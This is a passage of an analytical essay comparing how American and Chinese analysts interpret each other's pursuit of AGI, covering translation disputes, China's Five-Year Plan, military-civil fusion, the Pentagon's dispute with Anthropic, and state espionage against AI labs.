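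Lu's essay on AGI also appeared in Chinese in Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Members of the university's AI project wrote that collection after 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Scholars who meet Americans this often probably understand them better than most of their colleagues do, but they may also be less representative of the officials who never attend such talks.

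Machine translation can also mislead readers. The English version of the ChinaXiv study calls Genesis "FASST", the name of an older Energy Department initiative. One passage dates the department's report to 2020 and another to 2026, and the number of challenges changes from 26 to ten. An American analyst who read only that version might think the Chinese researchers were careless, but the translation software introduced at least some of the errors.

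Much Chinese reporting on Stargate also comes from American journalists. Ni and Huanqiu relied on The Wall Street Journal, and Yan on the news site Axios. The Chinese edition of Fortune ran *“星际之门”项目可能是科技界有史以来最大的赌博* (Goldman, 2025), a translation of an American reporter's article that called the project perhaps the biggest gamble in the history of technology. The same doubts in four Chinese outlets are therefore not four independent Chinese judgments, and an analyst in Washington who finds them may only be reading the American press in translation.

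Secret assessments are the largest gap in the evidence. Chinese intelligence officers may know things about American labs that scholars cannot publish, or they may rely on the same newspaper stories as the scholars and trust them more. Budgets and procurement notices would be better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than published essays are. If the science ministry began funding a program modeled on Li and Yang's mistaken description of Stargate, that would suggest the description had influenced policy, although the ministry could have made the same decision for other reasons.

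## How American analysts read China's AGI effort

American analysts of China also work mainly from public documents, and they disagree about what the documents show. Some argue that AGI has become a central aim of the Chinese state. Others argue that Beijing mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and that Washington wrongly assumes China is racing to build AGI because the United States is. Both camps cite the same speeches, plans and companies, and they seldom dispute the facts.

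The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that China is driving toward AGI. Its October 2025 article, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls AGI a "top-priority project" for the Party's technology planners. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, who helped compile the list of warning indicators for Chinese AI, also take the ambition seriously. CSET studied Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most were about routine applications, but enough dealt with possible precursors to AGI that it judged China's claims to be working toward AGI "genuine".

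The best-known skeptic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge in England, found little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top of the Chinese state in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (June 2025). He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the same case more briefly in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reached much the same conclusion in *Does China care about AGI?* (February 2026). A passage reprinted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real AGI race is mostly among American companies, and that many of the people who warn about China stand to gain from the warning. That is a good reason to check their claims, though they may still be right.

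### One phrase, two meanings

Much of the disagreement starts with 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. Hannas and Chang told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that people make too much of the difference. The researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as AGI, and Chinese authors often put "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese term. Hannas and Chang studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and concluded that both countries have the "same endgame" in mind.

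This is good evidence of how Chinese scientists use the phrase, but officials may use it more loosely. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. According to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first time the published summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted the idea. An article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, later explained the phrase by contrasting it with specialized AI, which can do only specific tasks.

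In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic read the People's Daily article as a sign that the leaders meant "general AI" to cover only systems that can handle several tasks, and Chan uses the article in a similar way. But the passage Chan quotes describes general AI as "strong AI" that can draw inferences as a person does. Strong AI is an older name for roughly human-level AI, so the article also gives some support to the AGI reading.

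Spending decisions are more informative than a newspaper's definition. After the Politburo meeting, China's industry ministry included 通用人工智能 in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk pointed out that the projects aimed for data centers with just 1,024 chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Officials may have had human-level AI in mind when they wrote the call, but they were not funding a race to build it.

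### What Xi said and left out

Xi Jinping led Politburo study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. In 2018 he urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI and called the technology a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global competition. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". It takes Xi's 2025 remarks about seizing the opportunity and winning the advantage as tacit endorsement of AGI, because DeepSeek's R1 model had appeared three months earlier and made the goal look attainable.

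Chan draws the opposite conclusion from Xi's failure to mention AGI in 2025. The full title of Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), includes Xi's instruction to "be strongly oriented toward applications". Xi also called for better Chinese chips and software, new AI laws and systems to monitor risks.

Both camps read these speeches so that no speech can count against their conclusions. Jamestown counts the term as evidence when it appears and assumes the idea is present even when the term is absent. Skeptics tend to choose the milder translation when the term appears and treat its absence as proof of indifference.

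It may be more useful to ask whom China's leaders listen to. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zheng Nanning, a scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Zheng believes AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act, and adjust to what happens. China's leaders have therefore heard from at least one person who takes AGI seriously, although the public record does not show what he told them about it or whether they agreed.

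### Broad use as a goal or as a route

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI+ plan, which directed every province and ministry to speed up the use of AI. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the plan calls for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035.

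Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the AI+ plan and compares it to Internet+, a 2015 program to spread internet use through the economy. Chan writes that nobody "won" the internet, and that countries competed over who could make the most of it. Jamestown Foundation nevertheless says the AI+ targets are linked to AGI, citing the plan's language about agents, large models for science and "AI-native" companies. It also says that AGI had entered the core of industrial strategy by June 2025, when the industry ministry held a meeting on AI in manufacturing. But the Chinese term it quotes from that meeting, 通用大模型, is weak evidence for a claim about AGI because it means "general large models", an ordinary name for systems like the one behind ChatGPT.

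The adoption targets fit the skeptics' view better. Serving AI to hundreds of millions of people takes many chips, and a government short of chips and racing to AGI would probably want to save more of them for training.

CSET's research on Wuhan is a more serious problem for the skeptics. CSET found that leading state-funded institutes see deployment as a possible way to reach AGI. The institutes are putting AI into the city's businesses and building a "social simulator" to extend it into daily life, so that the AI can learn from its surroundings. If this method works, an adoption drive is also a research program, and an analyst who classifies it as ordinary industrial policy will overlook its research purpose.

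Qian found similar thinking at many Chinese labs and universities. In one common version, a model learns from images as well as text, predicts how the world will respond to its actions, and acts through a robot. It learns from the results and tries again. Researchers who believe in this route expect AGI much later than American executives do. This approach also suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips.

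Chan warns that people in Washington tend to project their own attitudes onto Beijing and assume that China must be racing because America is. The skeptics risk a different kind of mirror-imaging when they treat broad use and AGI as alternatives, because this assumes the American route to AGI, in which a lab trains ever larger models on ever more chips. Still, Qian thinks Chinese officials probably back robots mainly to make up for a shrinking workforce.

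### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy through 2030. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the plan's most disputed clause, 探索通用人工智能发展路径. English-speaking specialists translated it differently, including the consultancy Trivium China in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* and the writer Johanna Costigan in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).

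| Source | Translation |
|---|---|
| Qian | "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" |
| Trivium China | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| Costigan, in DigiChina | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |

Qian makes the best argument for translating the phrase as AGI. The plan's next sentence calls for developing 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), so it treats them separately. Chinese companies already sell such models, and it would be odd to explore pathways toward something already on sale. Qian accepts that the phrase could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017, but thinks this is no longer true.

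The plan is much weaker evidence that Beijing considers AGI urgent. The LessWrong post notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page document. Costigan notes in DigiChina that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, omits AGI. Trivium China reads the plan's word "explore" as a sign that Beijing is unconvinced that current methods are the only route to more general AI, and perhaps reluctant to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

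The clause also echoes local measures from 2023, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, in which Beijing's city government promised to explore new paths toward 通用人工智能 through robots and brain-inspired systems. The national plan used almost the same wording three years later. This supports Jamestown's claim that the central government picks up ideas from local pilots, but it fits equally well with Qian's view that scientists have been pushing AGI from below by describing it in terms officials already favor. Chan found that the 2023 measures differed little from ordinary support for AI and in places used 通用人工智能 almost interchangeably with plain "AI".

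The rest of the plan shows that AI as a whole has become more important to China's leaders. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan (DigiChina). But most of those passages are about using AI, and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concluded that the plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy.

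### What the companies want and what they can afford

Some Chinese companies have stated their AGI goals too clearly for the translation to be disputed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English letters. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. He called it only a starting point and expected AI to develop into a self-improving superintelligence.

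The Jamestown Foundation cites Wu as evidence that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. Wu also had a commercial reason for his interest, one that an American executive might give shareholders. ChinaTalk reported his argument that AGI could do more than 80 percent of what people can do and, because wages make up half of the world's output, would create the largest industry on earth.

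The money available to these companies is modest by American standards. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of about $160 billion for each American company, roughly nine times as much.

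A spending gap can reflect a lack of interest or a lack of means. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate argued that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if export controls did not keep them from getting enough advanced chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that many sat underused in small data centers and no investor or official had consolidated them. The reply is persuasive about 2024, though less so if most of those chips were much weaker than Nvidia's best.

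After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. This is more revealing, because a government in a sprint would have bought as many of the chips as it could. Jamestown could explain the limits by arguing that Beijing expects a long contest in which Washington might cut off supplies again, but it would then have to give up its claim that China is in a sprint.

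Chan does see a "Manhattan Project-like program" in chips. He traces its urgency to American restrictions, which drove Beijing to seek its own supply chain. American analysts who look for signs of a Chinese crash program will therefore find real ones in semiconductors, including state money, secrecy and a promise of "extraordinary measures" in the Five-Year Plan. China would want such a program whether or not it was pursuing AGI.

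### Models that help build models

American labs increasingly expect to reach AGI by having AI do AI research, so that each generation of models helps build the next. Qian found Chinese labs doing similar work without describing it in those terms. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported in September 2025 that one of its systems had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It also said it fed records of AI agents at work directly back into training. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

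Neither organization mentioned recursive self-improvement, the usual name for this process. The Shanghai lab presented its work as part of the state's adoption drive. Qian doubts that either was hiding anything, because automating programming is useful whatever a lab believes about AGI.

This weakens any argument based on counting mentions of AGI. Chinese labs could come close to self-improving AI while their government writes little about it, a risk the skeptics have tended to neglect. But the same work is poor evidence of a state plan, because nearly every company that sells coding tools has a reason to do it.

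### The army's newspaper on AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he had no view into China's defense sector. This is the largest gap in the skeptics' case, since a secret AGI program would probably be there.

One of the few public glimpses is a full-page article published on January 21, 2025, in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, are both at China's National Defense University, which trains senior commanders. Hu, who has held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the army's first large computer war-gaming system. The article spells out 通用人工智能 once and then uses the English letters AGI. An editor's note defines the term as intelligence on a par with that of humans, so the milder translation does not work here.

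Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do much more than improve existing weapons, because it would also speed up science and technology. They expect it to favor attack over defense, making a first strike the best defense, and warn that this would create new security dilemmas. They also think each side could easily overestimate the other's AGI, because nobody has experience with it. They close by advising that AGI be studied and kept under human control, and that states guard against a surprise AGI attack by an adversary.

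The article suggests that some people near the top of China's military do think about AGI. The two officers' fear of a surprise attack contrasts with the confidence of many Chinese technologists. Several speakers at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 argued that China could quickly catch up if Americans reached a breakthrough first, as it had with electric cars and the internet (Chan). A government that believes this can wait, but one that shares the officers' fear may not feel able to.

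But the article doesn't propose a program, a budget or a date. Many of the authorities it cites are foreign, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, so it may show Chinese officers reacting to a Western debate. In the months that followed, published military writing turned to practical matters such as buying equipment and using DeepSeek's models. Janes, a defense publisher, likewise found that the Five-Year Plan's military priorities included AI, drones and networked information. The article is strong evidence that the Chinese military is aware of AGI but weak evidence that China is racing to build it, because an army would study AGI whether its government was racing, worried about a rival's program or being careful.

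### Whether the skeptics are still right

In September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and that it was unclear whether they even wanted it. The second claim has been harder to defend since the Five-Year Plan asked for pathways to AGI, because leaders who did not want AGI would have had no need to ask for them. A month after the plan came out, Chan told Congress that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. That claim also needs qualifying, since AGI may not be their main goal, but they do want researchers to explore it.

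The narrower claim, that Beijing is not running a crash program for AGI, has held up much better. Qian thinks the old reassurance about China is becoming harder to sustain, but still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and will change everything. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues saw no clear public sign that China was racing to build AGI. The evidence from 2026 mainly shows that Beijing is not indifferent to AGI. It does little to show whether the government is exploring AGI or racing toward it, since in either case it would put such a clause in a plan and fund institutes to work on it.

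### What would change minds

Chan names three developments that would make him reconsider his assessment: a rush to import American chips, a state takeover of computing power from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and a shift from open to closed models. ChinaTalk also watches for a radical concentration of resources together with a change in the tone of public statements.

Some of these signs could mislead. The Five-Year Plan already calls for national scheduling of computing power and for studies of very large clusters, which might look like the start of a takeover. Writing in DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads the national network as an efficiency measure, meant to send work to idle data centers. Reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models should make Chan somewhat less confident, though the motive could be commercial. The state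 taking chips from profitable services for one training project would be stronger evidence.

The Jamestown Foundation does not say what evidence would count against its thesis, but budgets would be a fair test. If the state's AGI institutes keep receiving small sums while spending on adoption grows, and if Beijing builds a very large computing cluster but uses it to run applications, AGI is probably not a top priority. The results from Wuhan matter more for testing Hannas and Chang's view. If the institutes there stop feeding what their systems learn back into research, the project will look much more like ordinary city automation.

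Ó hÉigeartaigh's blind spot requires different evidence, such as a military order for enough chips to train a leading model, which would be hard to explain as preparation for drones or logistics.

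## When a private company's plans are taken for the state's

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies. An American analyst looking for a Chinese government order will usually find a purchase by Alibaba, and a Chinese analyst looking for an American crash program will find data centers that Microsoft or OpenAI is paying for. Some analysts have treated a company's plans as the government's. The Jamestown Foundation cited an Alibaba executive's hopes for superintelligence as evidence of what the Party-state believes, and Li and Yang described Stargate as a national program.

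The attribution problem is the difficulty of telling a company's plans from the state's. It is hard because neither country's AI companies are fully separate from the state. Each government buys from its country's AI companies, regulates them and could take control of them in an emergency. Only some kinds of links between a company and a government are evidence of the government's intentions.

| Link | What it shows | What it leaves open |
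|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who can appoint directors and share in profits | Whether the state uses that power or only wants a return |
| Legal compulsion | What the state could demand | Whether it has demanded anything |
| Contract | What the state wants now and will pay for | What the company does with the rest of its staff and chips |
| Shared aims | Why the company might help willingly | Whether the government set the aim, or even agrees with it |

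A contract is usually the best evidence of a government's present intentions, because the government has to choose a supplier and pay it. Laws that let a government compel companies to help it are the weakest evidence, because they also apply to thousands of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### What Beijing can ask of a company

Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, a university laboratory may work on military problems, an arms maker may sell its inventions commercially, and a private company may bid for military orders. The policy became a national priority in 2017, according to *Red Lines*, a CNAS study of the security risks of Chinese AI (Remler, 2026). The policy is good evidence that China's leaders want commercial AI to reach the army, but it does not show which companies' work has reached it.

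The National Intelligence Law, also from 2017, requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work. Remler concludes that "any company can function as an instrument of state power" in China, and that no company could refuse a request from the Party. That is probably right, since Chinese courts answer to the Party and would give a company little protection. But the law applies to every company, from small restaurants to DeepSeek, so analysts cannot use it to identify which ones are actually working for the state.

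American law can also compel companies to help with foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government order communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Unlike a Chinese company, an American company can challenge such an order before independent judges, though this may not reassure the foreigners whose messages it hands over.

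The Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organization in any workplace with at least three Party members. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it usually has no such formal power, but it gives officials a channel to the managers. By the Party's count, 73 percent of private companies had a Party organization at the end of 2017. Even if every company in a secret AI program had one, finding a Party organization in a company would multiply the odds of such a program by only about 1.4 (100 divided by 73). For large technology companies, the multiplier would be closer to 1, because nearly all of them have a Party committee.

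State investment is more selective. Zhipu has taken money from funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, whereas DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. But cities invest in companies to attract jobs and tax revenue, and DeepSeek is at least as committed to AGI as Zhipu. The fields that state funds choose may be better evidence of the state's plans than their stakes in particular companies. Chan told Congress that robots and other AI with a physical body are a key target of China's new $138 billion national venture capital fund. That focus fits an industrial policy better than a rush to build AGI. The US government also buys stakes in companies, including about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

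### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The official said that DeepSeek was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and its suppliers. These mentions are weak evidence that the company itself helped, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and a military unit can run them without asking. Chinese military researchers had earlier built a tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, but their use of it did not make Meta a partner of the Chinese army. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided services to military research institutes. That would be a direct link to the army, but the official did not publish evidence for it.

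In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memorandum accusing Alibaba of giving technical support to Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. Alibaba denied the accusation, and the newspaper could not verify it.

On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. Congress ordered the list in 2021, to cover companies that contribute to China's defense industry as well as those the military controls. Tang (2026) reported in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* that the list grew from about 130 names to 188. A listed company can still do business in the United States, but it cannot win defense contracts and its reputation suffers.

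The Pentagon's published reasons are much broader than the memorandum's accusation. It listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as affiliates of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees industrial policy. It listed Unitree because the company had "knowingly received assistance" from the government in the form of an official designation as an innovative smaller company. Congress may have good reasons to keep such companies out of American defense contracts, but these grounds provide very little evidence that any of them works for the army, let alone on a state AGI project.

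Alibaba made a similar objection when it sued later that month. According to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026), the company argued that every business in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry's rules, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate". Alibaba also said it had an independent board and no military certification or license. The Pentagon's other ground was an affiliation with the commission that manages state-owned assets, and Alibaba denied any relationship with that body.

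*Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported the day after the announcement that Baidu had also rejected the label. The Chinese news site iFeng reported that Alibaba denied taking part in any military-civil fusion strategy and said the Pentagon had not replied to its written submissions. These denials are what Jervis called signals, because a company that did supply the army would have good reason to issue the same ones.

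The courts have not settled the matter. In October a federal judge in California granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction against a rule that kept the Pentagon from doing business with any company that lobbied for Alibaba. The judge did not decide whether Alibaba belonged on the list, according to Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). The drone maker DJI had lost its own challenge to the list in 2025. Even a final ruling would only establish whether a company meets the definition Congress wrote, and a company can meet it without taking part in a military AI program.

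### How far fusion works in practice

Contract notices are better evidence than the list because they record what the PLA bought. In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and identified 1,560 organizations that had won at least one. Of the 338 that had won two or more, close to three-quarters were outside the traditional defense industry and reported no state ownership. But the study also found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties were still the leading suppliers.

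Hundreds of private companies do sell AI to the army, so military-civil fusion is happening in practice. But more than three-quarters of the 1,560 winners got only one contract, so the spending looks scattered, whereas a crash program would concentrate it on one goal. The notices cannot rule out a secret program, because the army would not advertise one. They also predate the rush to adopt DeepSeek's models in 2025.

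The army's requests for bids also support this view. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found the requests strikingly open about sensitive needs, such as tools for generating and detecting deepfakes, and judged that the army was probably trying to reach commercial suppliers. The army would have less need to advertise if it could simply order what it wanted from any company, although its procurement rules may require open bidding for some purchases. Remler thinks no Chinese company could refuse the Party, but concedes that "practical friction" slows the army's adoption of civilian AI.

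### American labs and the Pentagon

By July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office had awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements show that the Pentagon wanted to use the results of the labs' research. They are poor evidence that it was directing that research, because the sums are small for companies that raise and spend tens of billions of dollars.

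In June 2025 the US Army Reserve had also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new advisory unit, Detachment 201. They were the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, OpenAI's chief product officer, and a former head of research at OpenAI. If the PLA had given the same rank to executives from Alibaba and DeepSeek, American analysts would almost certainly have cited it as proof of military-civil fusion. The American appointments made these executives part-time advisers but did not put their companies under military command.

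In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where agencies used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). By his estimate, Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote of using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". A reader in Beijing could understandably see the company as an arm of the American state.

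Chinese sources describe the ties between US AI companies and their government differently. When asked about Pentagon talks with AI companies, China's foreign ministry criticized the United States as a whole, without distinguishing the companies from the government. Lu Chuanying distinguishes the two but treats their goals as the same, whereas Li Yan doubted that Washington could even get rival companies to share their data.

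Chinese audiences could also have learned that a US company and its government can be in open conflict. In April the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) carried a plain news report on a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It quoted the acting attorney general as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

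The lawsuit grew out of two limits in Anthropic's contract terms. The Pentagon could use the company's Claude models for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting while these limits were in force, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop the limits and accept "all lawful uses".

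On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth made that language mandatory in every Pentagon AI contract. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the claim in his memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting a model to reliably do what people intend. For a Chinese analyst, the quoted sentence is far better evidence of American military intentions than anything Anthropic built or wrote, because it is the government's own instruction to its staff.

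Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from defense work, or compel it to serve without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

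Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon went ahead with the supply chain designation. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks.

Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. In August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation 2–1. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to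 punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it.

An analyst who inferred Anthropic's intentions from its clearance, its contract and its chief executive's patriotism would have been wrong about autonomous weapons. The dispute is weaker evidence that private companies restrain the American state, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. The break was also incomplete, since the California court noted that in August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive settings.

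Amodei also wanted strong controls on chip exports to China, but Washington had decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 there. A Chinese reader who mistook Anthropic's position for the government's would have expected a stricter policy than the one Washington chose.

### Chinese companies and Nvidia's chips

In China, some companies have wanted to use Nvidia's chips when officials discouraged it. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to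 run the model.

The companies wanted the best chips they could get, but the government wanted them to buy from Chinese chipmakers. An American analyst who counted the planned orders as a state stockpile would have had the government's policy backwards. According to Chan, Chinese chips had 41 percent of China's AI chip market by 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. American export controls account for much of that change, so it does not measure how far companies obeyed their own government.

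Still, the disagreement shows that the companies and the state wanted different things more than it shows that the companies are independent. The companies did not sue the regulator or publicly object on grounds of conscience, and Beijing has overruled bigger commercial plans, as when it halted the stock market debut of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group in November 2020, two days before trading was to begin. Sudden cancellations by several Chinese companies at once may therefore reveal much more about what the state wants than a company's orders, which may reveal little.

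### If the state could take over a lab

A military planner could object that this independence doesn't matter, because either government could take control of its labs when it chose. The planner has to prepare for what the rival could use in a war, and a company's policies can change in a day. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were only contract terms, which the company could not enforce technically, and it had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its models. A seized AI lab could also be useful sooner than a seized car factory. The factory would need months of refitting before it could make tanks, while a trained model is a set of files that officers could copy and run almost at once. If a lab built a system that promised decisive military power, its government would have a strong reason to take it.

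This argument is weak because for decades both governments have had the power to seize nearly any company in their territory, so that power cannot help an analyst judge whether either has begun a crash program this year. Applied evenly, the argument would also require Beijing to count the whole American data center boom as a military program and Washington to count every Chinese chatbot company as part of the PLA. Each government would then have grounds to race even if the other might not be racing.

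Seizure has drawbacks too. Engineers can resign, foreign customers can leave, and an American company can go to court. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but banned the company instead. A government that seizes a commercial lab also gets only what the lab has built, which may be a very good coding assistant rather than a weapon.

The planner's argument is strongest when applied to the worst case in a future war, but it is weak evidence of what a government is doing now. How much a lab's independence reassures a rival also depends on how close the lab is to AGI. If AGI is years away, outsiders would have time after a government takeover to notice that paying customers had lost access or that the lab's chips had moved to government work. If AGI is only weeks away, the rival might not see those signs in time to respond, so the lab's record of saying no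 to its government would do little to reassure it.

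## What exposed espionage does to each side's beliefs

A government that fears a sudden takeover of a rival's lab has good reason to spy on the lab, by recruiting an insider or breaking into its network, rather than wait for customers to complain that they have lost access. If the victim discovers the spying, it has to guess the purpose, and the evidence often fits the most alarming guess as well as any other.

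### The cybersecurity dilemma

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applies the security dilemma to hacking. Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, argues that two countries that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often think it prudent to break into each other's systems.

As a reviewer in Lawfare, an online magazine on security law, lays out the argument, attacks on computer networks take long preparation, so a government that wants the option of attacking in a crisis has to break in during peacetime. A government that wants only to defend itself also gains from breaking in, because it can see what a rival's hackers are planning. The victim feels threatened in both cases, since an intruder who came to watch can later decide to do damage.

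The United States has done this kind of defensive hacking. Americans hacked Chinese hackers in the 2000s to learn how they worked, Buchanan said in an interview with Sebenius (2017). The National Security Agency (NSA) got into the computers that Chinese operators used for intrusions and found the operators' tools, past victims and future targets, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*. A Chinese officer who discovered the NSA on those machines could not have known that it was there to protect American networks. Buchanan thinks victims are unlikely to recognize such intrusions as defensive.

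Intruders have at least three different purposes:

| Purpose | What the intruder does | What might reveal the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Reads messages, plans and personnel files | Interest in people and decisions, not designs |
| Catching up | Copies designs, code or trained models | The material turns up in a product or a pitch to investors |
| Preparing sabotage | Studies the controls of power, water or communications and keeps a way back in | The network holds little worth reading |

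In February 2024, American agencies announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they call Volt Typhoon, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt those networks, partly because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denied involvement.

Knowing which systems an intruder entered at an AI lab would reveal little about the intruder's purpose, because someone with access to the lab's trained models could study them, copy them or tamper with them.

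Discovered spying does not always cause alarm, however. In 2015 the United States found that hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a federal agency. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". American officials were angry about the loss but regarded it as the kind of monitoring their own services would have done. The danger is greater when the victim thinks it may have lost a decisive technology, or control of something it needs in a war.

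### Copying to catch up

The case of Linwei Ding, a former software engineer at Google, is the best documented, because a jury and then a judge examined the evidence. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of those chips into a supercomputer.

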